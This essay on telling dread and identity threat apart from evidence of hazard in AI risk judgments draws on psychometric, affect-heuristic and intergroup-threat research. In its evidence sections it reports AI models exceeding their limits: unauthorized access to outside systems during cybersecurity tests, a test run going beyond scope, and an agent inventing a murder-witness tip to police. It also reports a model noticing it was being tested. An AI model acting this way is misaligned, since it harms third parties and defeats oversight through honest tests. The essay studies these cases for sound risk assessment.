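# Separating dread and identity threat from evidence of hazard in judgments of AI risk

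## What dread, identity threat and hazard mean

Judging AI risk means estimating how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some harm and how bad that harm would be. People base these judgments on feeling as well as on evidence such as accidents and test results. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how feeling affects judgments of danger, at first for technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. A separate line of research, on conflict between human groups, examines the discomfort people feel when another group seems to endanger their safety, values or standing, and researchers have since applied it to machines. Anyone who has to assess how dangerous an AI system is needs both bodies of work, because a single worry about AI often combines a claim about harm with a sense of lost standing.

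The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter voiced such a worry in a June 2023 podcast interview, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts. He thought it conceivable that AI systems would destroy humanity. Even if they did not, he thought they would make humanity "a very small phenomenon" beside something people could understand no better than cockroaches understand people. He said the systems made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior", and that he thought about this every day.

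Evidence can count for or against the claim that AI might destroy humanity, whereas Hofstadter's feeling of inferiority is a fact about him. His prediction that AI will soon "eclipse" humanity could describe a hazard or only a threat to identity, since people might lose control of their future or might live on safely as the second-best thinkers on the planet. Hofstadter noted that GPT-4 might do in a second what took him an hour. A system that fast is humbling to work beside, and it would be hard to stop if it did something harmful. Each new sign of ability therefore adds to both the danger and the discomfort, and a person who feels both cannot easily tell which one changed their estimate of the risk. Hofstadter also said in the interview that the same handover might be acceptable if it took hundreds of years, so part of what frightened him was the pace, which is relevant to hazard because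 it affects whether people have time to adapt.

### Hazard, risk and feeling

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model* (Gruetzmacher, 2024) explains that workplace safety specialists assess risk by combining a hazard with people's exposure to it. A toxic solvent in a sealed drum is therefore a hazard that poses little risk. Similarly, an AI model that can find software flaws is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it and against which defences. A hazard signal is an observation that is more likely if a stated harm is coming than if it is not.

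Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad. Dread is a narrower, stronger feeling of horror at a hazard. Psychologists also sort feelings by their source. An integral feeling comes from the thing being judged, as when someone reads about an AI agent that broke out of its test environment and feels uneasy about AI agents. An incidental feeling comes from elsewhere, such as a bad night's sleep, and colours the judgment anyway. Incidental feelings carry no information about the hazard. Integral feelings may carry some, but not always. A chess player's humiliation at losing to a computer is integral because the computer caused it, but it isn't evidence about whether the computer can hurt anyone.

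### The dread factor and the unknown factor

The standard way to measure how people see hazards is the psychometric paradigm, which goes back to *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978). Fischhoff and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

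In both studies, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Four concerned knowledge and time: how well the people exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, how new it is, and whether death is immediate or delayed. Another four covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can avert the harm, whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Only one measured feeling, ranging from risks that people "can think about reasonably calmly" to those they dread "on the level of a gut reaction".

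The researchers then averaged the answers, which left a table of 30 rows and nine columns, and looked for columns that rose and fell together. Factor analysis replaces such columns with a few combined dimensions, or factors. Two factors were enough to account for 84% of the variation in the 2013 ratings. The unknown factor reflects how new, delayed and poorly understood a risk is. The dread factor mainly reflects how dreaded, uncontrollable and catastrophic a risk seems to people, and to a lesser degree how fatal and involuntary it seems.

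The dread factor combines felt dread with beliefs about the hazard that may be true, so a high score does not show that someone is being emotional. A hazard can also score high on one ingredient and low on another. Participants in 2013 rated surgery high for felt dread (4.58) and low for killing many people at once (2.28), but rated railways low for dread (2.47) and high for killing many people at once (5.08).

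The make-up of the dread factor has also changed over time. In 1978 controllability and voluntariness belonged mainly to the unknown factor. By 2013 controllability had moved to the dread factor, and voluntariness was split evenly between the two. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that the dread factor predicted how risky people thought an item was, but the felt-dread scale alone did not once they controlled for the other eight scales. This is weak evidence that felt dread makes no difference, because there were only 30 items and the scales overlap so much. The ratings were also averaged across people, so a pattern across the 30 hazards need not hold for any individual.

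AI was not among the 30 items. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Someone could agree with both descriptions without feeling dread.

### The affect heuristic

People who use the affect heuristic judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their overall feeling about it. Someone who likes AI will rate its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it will do the opposite, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. Psychologists have tested for the heuristic in experiments by checking whether a person's two judgments move in opposite directions, even when new information concerns only one of them. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between average risk and average benefit ratings across their 30 items. This is not evidence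 against the heuristic, because each participant rated only risk or only benefit, so no one's feeling could shape both answers.

### Sandman's formula

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, described the gap between experts and the public with the formula "risk = hazard + outrage". Hazard is the expected damage, and outrage is whatever else upsets people about a risk. *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) includes coercion, unfairness, dread, catastrophic potential, control by others and untrustworthy sources. In Sandman's account, experts respond to hazard and the public responds to outrage, so either group can be alarmed by a risk while the other is indifferent.

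Sandman uses "hazard" for what risk assessors call risk, as Gruetzmacher points out, and "risk" for perceived risk. Sandman adds hazard and outrage because he thought lay readers would follow addition more easily, while Gruetzmacher multiplies them. Addition allows outrage alone to make a harmless thing seem risky, but multiplication gives zero perceived risk whenever the hazard is zero. That does not fit the worker in Gruetzmacher's own example, who panics over a smell after air sampling has shown very low exposure. Neither version has units, so both are better read as reminders than as equations.

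As a tool for judging AI, the formula lacks a term for benefit as well as units. It also treats outrage as separate from hazard, although several of the twelve components of outrage carry information about hazard. For example, a developer that conceals its safety tests gives people reason both to be angry and to think the system more dangerous. None of the twelve components concerns human standing, so a machine that embarrassed its users by outthinking them could score low on all of them.

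### Threats to safety, values and standing

Social psychologists developed intergroup threat theory to explain hostility between human groups. It distinguishes realistic threats, which are to safety, jobs or resources, from symbolic threats, which are to values, identity or worldview. Either kind can fall on an individual or a whole group. The theory concerns what people perceive, so a threat in this sense may not correspond to a hazard. Stephan and Stephan (2016), in *Intergroup Threats*, argue that perceived threat activates biases and makes thinking less effective, which would matter to an assessor even when the threat is real.

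Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) applied the theory to medicine in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, assuming that patients regard AI as an outside group. In one experiment, 330 people read about a genetic screening service in which either AI alone or a doctor using AI produced the report. People were less willing to accept the report from AI alone. Worry about privacy, a realistic threat to the individual, statistically accounted for 27% of the difference. Fear that AI would overlook what was unique about the patient, which the researchers classed as a symbolic threat, accounted for 12.5%, and the threat to medical jobs for 8%. They found no reliable effect for symbolic threat to the group.

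Some survey items labeled as symbolic threat may also measure expectations of practical harm. One such item was that "no treatment plan can be made based on my special condition". A patient who agrees may feel slighted, but may also be predicting bad treatment, which is a claim about harm. The single item for symbolic threat to the group was that AI would threaten the country's health care system, which many people would see as a practical matter. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) describes a more general problem, which is that realistic and symbolic threat rose and fell together in most earlier studies, so nobody could separate their effects. The study varied the two independently among simulated agents. Realistic threat had the stronger effect, but symbolic threat could drive hostility when material danger was low. People may not behave as the simulated agents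 did.

Identity threat is the feeling that who one is, or what one's group is worth, is in danger. Two forms come up repeatedly with AI.

Distinctiveness threat comes from a blurred line between humans and machines. For example, Hofstadter said that GPT-4 seemed to have something that merited the word "I", and that the human mind now looked less mysterious to him than when he wrote his books. A machine could provoke this feeling without ever harming anyone or taking anyone's job.

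Status threat comes from a possible loss of rank. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the graduate students who told him the news were morose and wondered whether everything might soon be over for young mathematicians like themselves. He wondered whether human mathematicians would be left only to choose the questions and try to understand the answers. For the students, a loss of rank could also mean a loss of income, so the same news could be both a status threat and a realistic threat. This anecdote can't separate the two, but experiments can sometimes vary them independently.

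### The four cases

Feeling and hazard can each be present or absent, which gives four cases. The table illustrates them with one manager and one harm, an AI agent deleting a company's records.

| | Hazard present: the agent can delete records | Hazard absent: the agent can only read them |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling present:** the manager dreads the agent | Alarm that fits the facts | False alarm |
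| **Feeling absent:** the manager is at ease with it | Missed danger | Calm that fits the facts |

The manager can tell which row she is in from how she feels, but she has to check the agent's permissions to find the column. A match between her feeling and the facts doesn't show that she reasoned well, because a manager who dreads every new machine will be right about the one that can delete the records. Sandman treats both mismatches, the false alarm and the missed danger, as practical problems. "Sometimes the problem is too little outrage", he says in *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a profile by AIHA, a professional association for workplace health. But his division between experts who respond to hazard and a public that responds to outrage fits AI poorly, because Hofstadter and Aaronson are experts assessing systems that compete with them at the work they are known for.

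Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how discomfort might make a danger seem greater. They told all 446 participants that surgical robots were as accurate as surgeons. Willingness to have the operation still fell from 4.47 out of 5 with a human surgeon to 3.40 with an autonomous robot, and people felt more nervous, worried and afraid about the robot. The result is only suggestive, because willingness is not an estimate of danger, the anxiety accounted for about 17% of the drop, and a patient could sensibly care about something other than accuracy, such as who answers for a mistake.

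Discomfort can also hide a danger by leading someone to deny the ability that creates it. Anyone who believes AI cannot do something has no reason to consider the harms that depend on it. When Aaronson wrote about the Erdős result, many of his readers replied that Erdős's problems had never been serious mathematics and that the deeper fields remained untouched. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge said that he had got Anthropic models to prove a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859. The proof, he said, took 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson relayed the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

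The readers' error does not show why they made it. A leading geometer told Aaronson that people say whatever they need to in order to cope, but there were also ordinary reasons for doubt in May. Aaronson himself gave one, which was that the public heard little about the hundreds of problems on which the model had failed. He also describes a case in which the AI label seems to have shaped people's judgments. A user of the social network X posted a real Monet, described it as an AI-made imitation, and asked what made it worse than the real thing. Many art lovers explained at length that it was lifeless and lacked depth. This is more a demonstration than an experiment, because the question invited people to find fault and only those who wanted to answer did so.

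Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) extends the complaint from ability to danger. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or once AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. Now, he says, people respond to each such event by claiming that no one ever doubted it, then name a later event that would change their minds. A proof in number theory is evidence of ability but, taken alone, says little about harm. An agent's escape from its test environment is direct evidence about whether people can control such systems, yet someone used to dismissing the proofs may dismiss the escape too.

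## Writing the worry down as a claim about harm

It is easy to keep naming a later event that would change one's mind, as the sceptics in Aaronson's account do, when nobody has written down the earlier one. The first step in judging a worry about AI is therefore to write it as a claim about harm, before new evidence arrives, in a form that could turn out to be wrong. The claim needs six entries. The manager who dreads her company's AI agent might fill them in like this:

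- Who would suffer: the company's customers, whose order records the agent can reach.
- Causal path: the agent misreads an instruction to tidy the database and tries to delete current records, its permissions let it, and the backup fails.
- How badly: the company loses a year of orders and spends $200,000 rebuilding them.
- By when: within a year of installing the agent.
- How likely: 0.1%.
- What observation would lower the estimate: the agent finishes 1,000 tidying jobs on a copy of the database without deleting anything it should have kept.

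She estimates the probability from the steps in the causal path. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent will try such a deletion during the year, a 50% chance that its permissions will then allow it, and a 1% chance that the backup will then fail. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. She has to estimate each figure as if the earlier steps had happened, because a backup that fails 1% of the time on ordinary days may fail far more often if the agent can delete the backup too. Her dread may be as strong as before, but a colleague can now dispute a specific figure, such as the 1%.

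The claim should state severity and likelihood separately, because multiplying them can give the same result for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Members of a panel also need a shared scale of severity, such as the one in a 2026 Delphi study, which surveyed experts in repeated rounds.

The last entry is something she is more likely to see if the harm is not coming, and can look for before the year ends. Someone who says that nothing would lower the estimate may be objecting on principle rather than making a forecast. A colleague who feels at ease with the agent should fill in the same entries, with a lower probability and an observation that would raise it.

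### Ranking the evidence

Every step in a causal path needs evidence. The strongest kind is usually a recorded incident, followed by a test of what a system can do or tends to do, then a mechanism known from similar cases, then a theoretical argument. Going down this list, an assessor has to assume more to get from the evidence to the harm. The ranking is only a rule of thumb, since a careful test can outweigh a badly documented incident.

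A recorded incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory. Estimating how often it happens also requires counting the occasions when it could have happened but did not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on which occasions are counted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, which gives a rate of one incident in 120 million transcripts. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. An earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three of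 the incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts, a rate some 2,500 times higher. That scan also missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, so a low count may only mean that the search was inadequate.

In a test, researchers can count every attempt, but they also choose the conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 11% and 35%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. The rate is therefore good evidence of how the model behaves without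 those safeguards, but it tells us little about what an ordinary customer will encounter. The nine runs also affected real people and organizations, so they are recorded incidents as well as test results.

A reassuring test result can mislead too. Anthropic has a set of scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame a person for financial crimes. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on the company's test for such behaviour. Yet Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results on these scenarios for Haiku 4.5 itself, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested and Anthropic did not trust it to behave the same way in a real emergency. Tests of ability have a different weakness, since a model may fail only because the testers did not find the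 right way to ask.

If nobody has recorded an incident or run a test, an assessor can check whether each step on the path to harm already happens elsewhere. People sometimes send the police false tips, and a detective who believes one wastes time on it. A false tip from an AI agent would waste time in the same way. The comparison is less useful for estimating how many false tips to expect, because a person with a grudge may send one and an agent could send thousands.

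When a harm has no precedent, such as the destruction of humanity that Hofstadter thought conceivable, the evidence for the risk may be mostly theoretical argument. Such argument can show which assumptions lead to the harm and where to look for further evidence, but it supports the conclusion only as far as those assumptions are likely. A claim that rests on theory alone should be given a wide range of probabilities, which need not be low.

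### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes this text and the model's instructions, which barred buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid ordinary forms.

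Anthropic told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the event. The police then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

A machine posing as a witness to a murder is easy to dread, so it helps to separate what happened from what could happen next. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor of AI news that distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in the monitor, concerns blackmail and cheating that occurred only in simulations. The Philadelphia tip calls for two claims, because it did a little harm and showed how more could happen.

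| | Harm that occurred | Harm the tip makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Philadelphia police staff | Detectives anywhere in the US, victims' families, and anyone a false tip describes |
| **Causal path** | Claude submits an invented tip; police later have to trace it | An AI agent invents a tip, the spam filter passes it and a detective acts on it |
| **How badly** | Some staff time; no investigation diverted | Wasted hours at least; at worst, suspicion of an innocent person |
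| **By when** | July to October 2026 | End of 2027 |
| **How likely** | Certain | Between 14% and 89% that a tip gets past a filter; lower that a detective acts on it |
| **What would lower the estimate** | Nothing further on likelihood; distress to a family would raise the severity | Current models leave tip forms alone in repeated tests, or filters stop every false tip that testers plant |

Anthropic's own assessment belongs in the middle column. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". A company has reason to play down its own accidents, but the police account also indicates that the tip misled nobody. The main burden came afterwards, when officers had to search their records and, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia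 Police*, department officials met Anthropic's representatives.

The range in the right-hand column comes from two unknowns, the number of false tips that AI agents will send (*n*) and the chance that a filter passes any one of them (*p*). If the tips are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three tips and a 5% pass rate give 14%, while ten tips and a 20% pass rate give 89%. These inputs are guesses, and the one tip that a filter is known to have stopped is too little evidence to estimate *p* well. The range is too wide to settle whether to worry, but *n* and *p* are the numbers worth finding out.

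The estimate also depends on why the model did it. If the cause was a gap in the instructions, a ban on submitting forms should fix it. If the model will invent a witness whenever a task seems to call for one, a ban may fail on the next site with an unfamiliar kind of form. Fortune mentions a second case, in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first, which is some evidence against the first explanation. Running the original task again with forms banned would help show which explanation is right. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training. The suspension lowers the risk from its own tests but not from agents that the public already uses.

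The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", which is a complaint about how Anthropic treated them. The delay is also relevant to the hazard, because if a developer takes 81 days to report a false tip, one that did reach a detective could mislead an investigation for just as long.

### When lost standing is itself the harm

Some people fear losing their purpose or professional identity more than they fear injury. The graduate students who brought Aaronson the news about Erdős's conjecture are an example. An assessor who lists only deaths, injuries and financial losses will leave this fear out.

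Occupational health research gives a reason to count identity threat as a harm. In *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026) reviewed 216 sources on the dangers of AI to workers and sorted them into 14 categories. One category, separate from physical trauma and job loss, is "threats to sense of self and identity", which covers loss of self-esteem and difficulty identifying with one's role at work. Twenty-seven sources supported it, the same number as supported physical trauma, while 120 supported job loss.

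As Schulte and colleagues warn, these counts measure how much people have written about each hazard, not how large it is. The lead author drew up the categories before the review began, and the review neither added nor rejected any. The sources include opinion pieces as well as studies, although 13 of the 27 on identity were primary research. The review therefore shows that specialists take identity loss seriously as a possible harm to workers, but not how common or how bad it is.

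One argument against counting a loss of rank as harm is that it need not leave anyone worse off in other ways. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and people still play chess for pleasure and for a living. Rank is also relative. A gifted new colleague lowers the standing of everyone else in the department, but people don't consider her a workplace hazard. Counting discomfort as harm also risks circularity, because stronger discomfort would then prove greater harm, and the assessor would be using the feeling as evidence after setting out to separate the two.

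These objections are good reasons not to count the sting of being outdone. They are weaker against a loss that lasts, such as a teacher who keeps her salary but finds for years that her work has no point. An assessor can count that kind of loss as long as the claim could turn out to be false. One of the graduate students might record the Erdős result on three lines, with her own probabilities:

| Type of harm | Claim | How likely | What would lower the estimate |
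|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical danger** | None: the proof gives no path to injury | No entry | Not applicable |
| **Income** | She cannot find a research post by 2030 because departments hire fewer mathematicians | 40% | Departments advertise as many posts in 2028 as in 2025 |
| **Professional identity** | At the end of 2028 she finds her work pointless in most weeks, even if her career prospects are good | 25% | A monthly diary shows her interest returning within a year |

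The words "even if her career prospects are good" keep the third line from counting the worry in the second line twice. This overlap is easy to miss, and Schulte and colleagues list a greater fear of being replaced among the effects of identity loss. The student should not add the lines into one score, because a reader could then mistake her loss of purpose for physical danger. If she tells a newspaper that AI is dangerous, she should say which line she means.

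### Common failures

Some claims are too vague to be proven wrong. "AI will change what it means to be human" doesn't specify who would be harmed, how, or by when, so any future will seem to confirm it. The reassuring claim that "people will always stay in control" has the same problem until someone specifies which people, which systems, and what would count as losing control.

Other worries state a severity but no path to the harm. "AI could kill everyone" describes the worst possible outcome but none of the steps towards it, so the horror of the outcome takes the place of evidence. The remedy is to write out at least one path and note the kind of evidence behind each step. If every step rests on theoretical argument, the record should include that.

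A missing probability is harder to spot when the path to harm is spelled out, because a detailed story sounds well researched. In one such story, an agent invents a tip, the filter passes it, a detective believes it, the police question an innocent man and a newspaper prints his name. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance. A sixth step would make the story more vivid but no more likely. Reassuring stories have the same flaw, since a plan in which the developer notices the error, corrects it and warns the police in time also needs every step to work.

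## Measuring dread and its effect on ratings of AI risk

Even when an assessor writes down a severity and a probability, feelings may have influenced both. Checking for this requires a measure of feelings that does not also measure beliefs about the hazard, and experiments that test whether feelings change people's estimates.

### Measuring the feeling itself

The dread factor mixes felt dread with beliefs about the hazard, and researchers disagree about how much feeling it measures. *Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015) reviews the dispute, which centres on an influential version of the factor that the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues published in 1980. The risk researcher Lennart Sjöberg argued in the 2000s that "dread" was a misleading name for it, because only one item concerned emotion and items about severe consequences dominated. Fischhoff and his colleagues had called their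 corresponding factor "severe" in 1978. Slovic and Ellen Peters, however, wrote in 2006 that the early studies had shown feelings of dread to be the main influence on public perceptions of risk.

Griffiths tested the two views on 1,838 people from 28 countries. Some rated six hazards on a neutrally worded questionnaire, and others on one worded to arouse emotion. The emotional wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, while estimates of severity hardly changed. Griffiths concluded that the factor is mostly an unemotional measure of how bad the consequences would be. That conclusion assumes the wording aroused enough feeling to affect the ratings, but people who already dreaded a hazard may have felt that dread even when the wording was neutral.

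A more direct method is to ask people what they feel. Petrova, Cokely and colleagues developed the Berlin Emotional Responses to Risk Instrument in seven studies with 2,120 adults, reported in *Measuring feelings about choices and risks*. After reading about a risk, people rate from 1 to 7 how anxious, afraid, worried, assured, hopeful and relieved they feel. The negative score is the average of the first three ratings, and the positive score is the average of the last three.

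It matters to keep the scores separate because a person can have positive and negative feelings at the same time. Suppose the manager reads what her company's AI agent can do and rates herself 5 for anxious, 6 for afraid, 6 for worried, 2 for assured, 5 for hopeful and 2 for relieved. Her negative score is 5.7 and her positive score is 3. A single scale from bad to good would have hidden her hope that the agent will save her some work.

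In the first study, 256 American men read that screening for prostate cancer did not reduce deaths from the disease and could cause substantial harm. Men with higher negative scores thought their risk of cancer was greater, and those with higher positive scores saw more benefit in screening despite what they had read. These are correlations, so a belief in screening may have produced the positive feelings rather than the reverse.

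The instrument has limits for studying dread of AI. "Afraid" is the closest of its six words to dread, but it also covers much milder fears. The instrument also relies on people noticing and admitting what they feel, which experts who pride themselves on detachment may not do. And researchers can't tell whether the AI system caused the feeling unless people also answer the same questions before they read about the system.

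### How one feeling can shape two ratings

Earlier surveys had found the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit that the affect heuristic predicts. This is odd because actual risk and benefit seem more likely to rise together. Societies tend to ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones that remain should mostly be useful. But the surveys could not show that feeling was responsible, because people asked about risk might have deliberately subtracted the benefits and reported the net risk.

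*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments. The first assumed that deliberate subtraction takes time, whereas a feeling is available at once. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half had unlimited time. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with an on-screen clock that turned from green to red.

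The researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. The average was −.45 under time pressure and −.33 without it. If time pressure made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction about 5% of the time, and in either direction about 11% of the time. The researchers also calculated the correlation across students for each item. The average was −.37 under time pressure and −.12 without it, and the correlation was stronger under pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it was .07 without time pressure and −.71 with it.

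These results weakly support the affect heuristic. The sample was small, and the time pressure was mild, since the hurried students averaged about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5.

In the second experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each passage covered only risk or only benefit. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about how useful it was.

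People varied a lot around these averages. Only half of the 657 readings changed the rating they were meant to change. In those cases, the other rating moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. The heuristic therefore describes a tendency in a group, and any one person may not be using it.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment, but not the one on time pressure, with 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain. Passages about high risk lowered ratings of benefit by an average of 1.01 points out of 10, and passages about low risk raised them by 0.74. Passages about high benefit lowered ratings of risk by 0.62. Passages about low benefit also lowered ratings of risk, by 0.14, instead of raising them as predicted.

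Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefit may not arouse much feeling. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, because nobody would tolerate a technology that was both.

The replication gives good evidence that information about risk changes ratings of benefit. Efendic and colleagues point out that it does not show that feeling causes the change, because neither team measured feeling between the passage and the second rating. Someone who reads that nuclear plants can fail in unpredictable ways may reason that the plants need expensive safeguards and are therefore less useful. Others may treat "risky" as another word for "bad".

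### Road deaths after September 2001

Dread may also change what people do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer reasoned that some of them would drive instead, which is more dangerous over the same distance. He compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for the previous five years. In 2006 he estimated that about 1,500 more people than expected had died on American roads in the twelve months after the attacks, roughly six times the number killed aboard the four hijacked planes.

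Critics have questioned whether a switch from planes to cars caused these deaths. In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues reported that the rise in road deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks in New York, and came with a rise in impaired driving. This suggests that people drove worse because of stress, drink and drugs, rather than drove more because they were afraid to fly.

Gigerenzer also counted deaths without measuring dread. Some travelers may have driven because airlines had cut flights or security queues had grown. Nobody knew in the autumn of 2001 whether more hijackings would follow, so avoiding planes was not obviously a mistake. The figure of 1,500 is best read as an estimate of the extra deaths from all these causes, probably including dread. Even so, the case illustrates that people who avoid a dreaded hazard still face the risks of whatever they use instead. For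 example, a hospital that rejects an AI system for reading scans still has the errors its radiologists make when they are tired.

### What surveys of AI have found

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. Each person saw a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "improves our health" and "is misused by criminals". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100.

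Statements that people rated as riskier tended to get lower benefit ratings (a correlation of −.52). Ratings of overall value rose with perceived benefit (β = .710) and fell with perceived risk (β = −.504), where β is the weight of each rating when the other stays the same. Together, perceived benefit and risk accounted for 96% of the differences in value between statements. Expected likelihood had no reliable relation to value (.05) or to risk (.15).

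The wording of the survey may explain why people seemed to ignore probability. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), the question about value begins "Assuming this development comes true", so anyone who followed that instruction would have set likelihood aside. The question about risk has no such opening, and people could have answered it with or without assuming that the development would happen.

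Some answers suggest that people took likelihood into account. The destruction of humanity is surely the worst outcome on the list, yet people gave it a less negative value than misuse by criminals (−43 against −66) and a lower risk rating than AI writing the news by itself (42 against 50). They thought the destruction of humanity was fairly unlikely (−20) and criminal misuse very likely (68), which may be why they rated extinction more mildly.

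The inverse correlation between risk and benefit is also ambiguous. Many of the statements describe something plainly good or plainly bad, and people can judge criminal misuse to be both risky and useless without relying on a mental shortcut. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of topics could have produced a spurious correlation.

People who saw more risk on average across their 15 statements also saw less benefit (−.64). The choice of topics is less likely to explain this second result, but the result could also arise without dread. Someone who thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes has good reason to expect it to be both dangerous and not much use.

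Participants also answered quickly. The median participant finished the whole survey in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings. That isn't much longer than the limit Finucane and colleagues set to create time pressure.

### Comparing the public with experts

In the 2025 paper, Brauner and colleagues compared the same 1,100 people with 119 academics who work on AI.

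| | Public | Academic experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected likelihood** | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| **Risk** | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| **Benefit** | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| **Overall value** | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| **Correlation between risk and benefit** | −.64 | −.30 |
| **Weight of benefit in overall value** | .70 | .62 |
| **Weight of risk in overall value** | −.36 | −.20 |

The experts expected AI to do more, with less risk and more benefit, than the public did. The gap in risk ratings was especially wide for self-driving cars, which the public rated at 36 and the experts at −11. The correlation between risk and benefit was weaker among the experts, which could mean that they judged the two more separately and relied less on an overall feeling.

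However, the experts differed from the public in more than expertise. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of them were men, compared with 48%. Older members of the public saw somewhat more risk in AI, so age might explain part of the gap. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and published email addresses, and most of the experts were based in Germany. People who choose careers in AI also probably like it, which could lower their ratings of risk just as dread could raise the public's.

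*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered US voters and about 120 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Both groups considered 18 risks over the next decade or two, including job losses, terrorist attacks and human extinction. They rated the likelihood of each risk as a percentage and, separately, its impact on a scale from negligible to catastrophic.

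The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did. But both groups rated existential risks, such as the collapse of civilization, as less likely and more damaging than economic and ethical ones. So lay people can judge an outcome to be both terrible and improbable when a survey has separate, clear questions about likelihood and damage.

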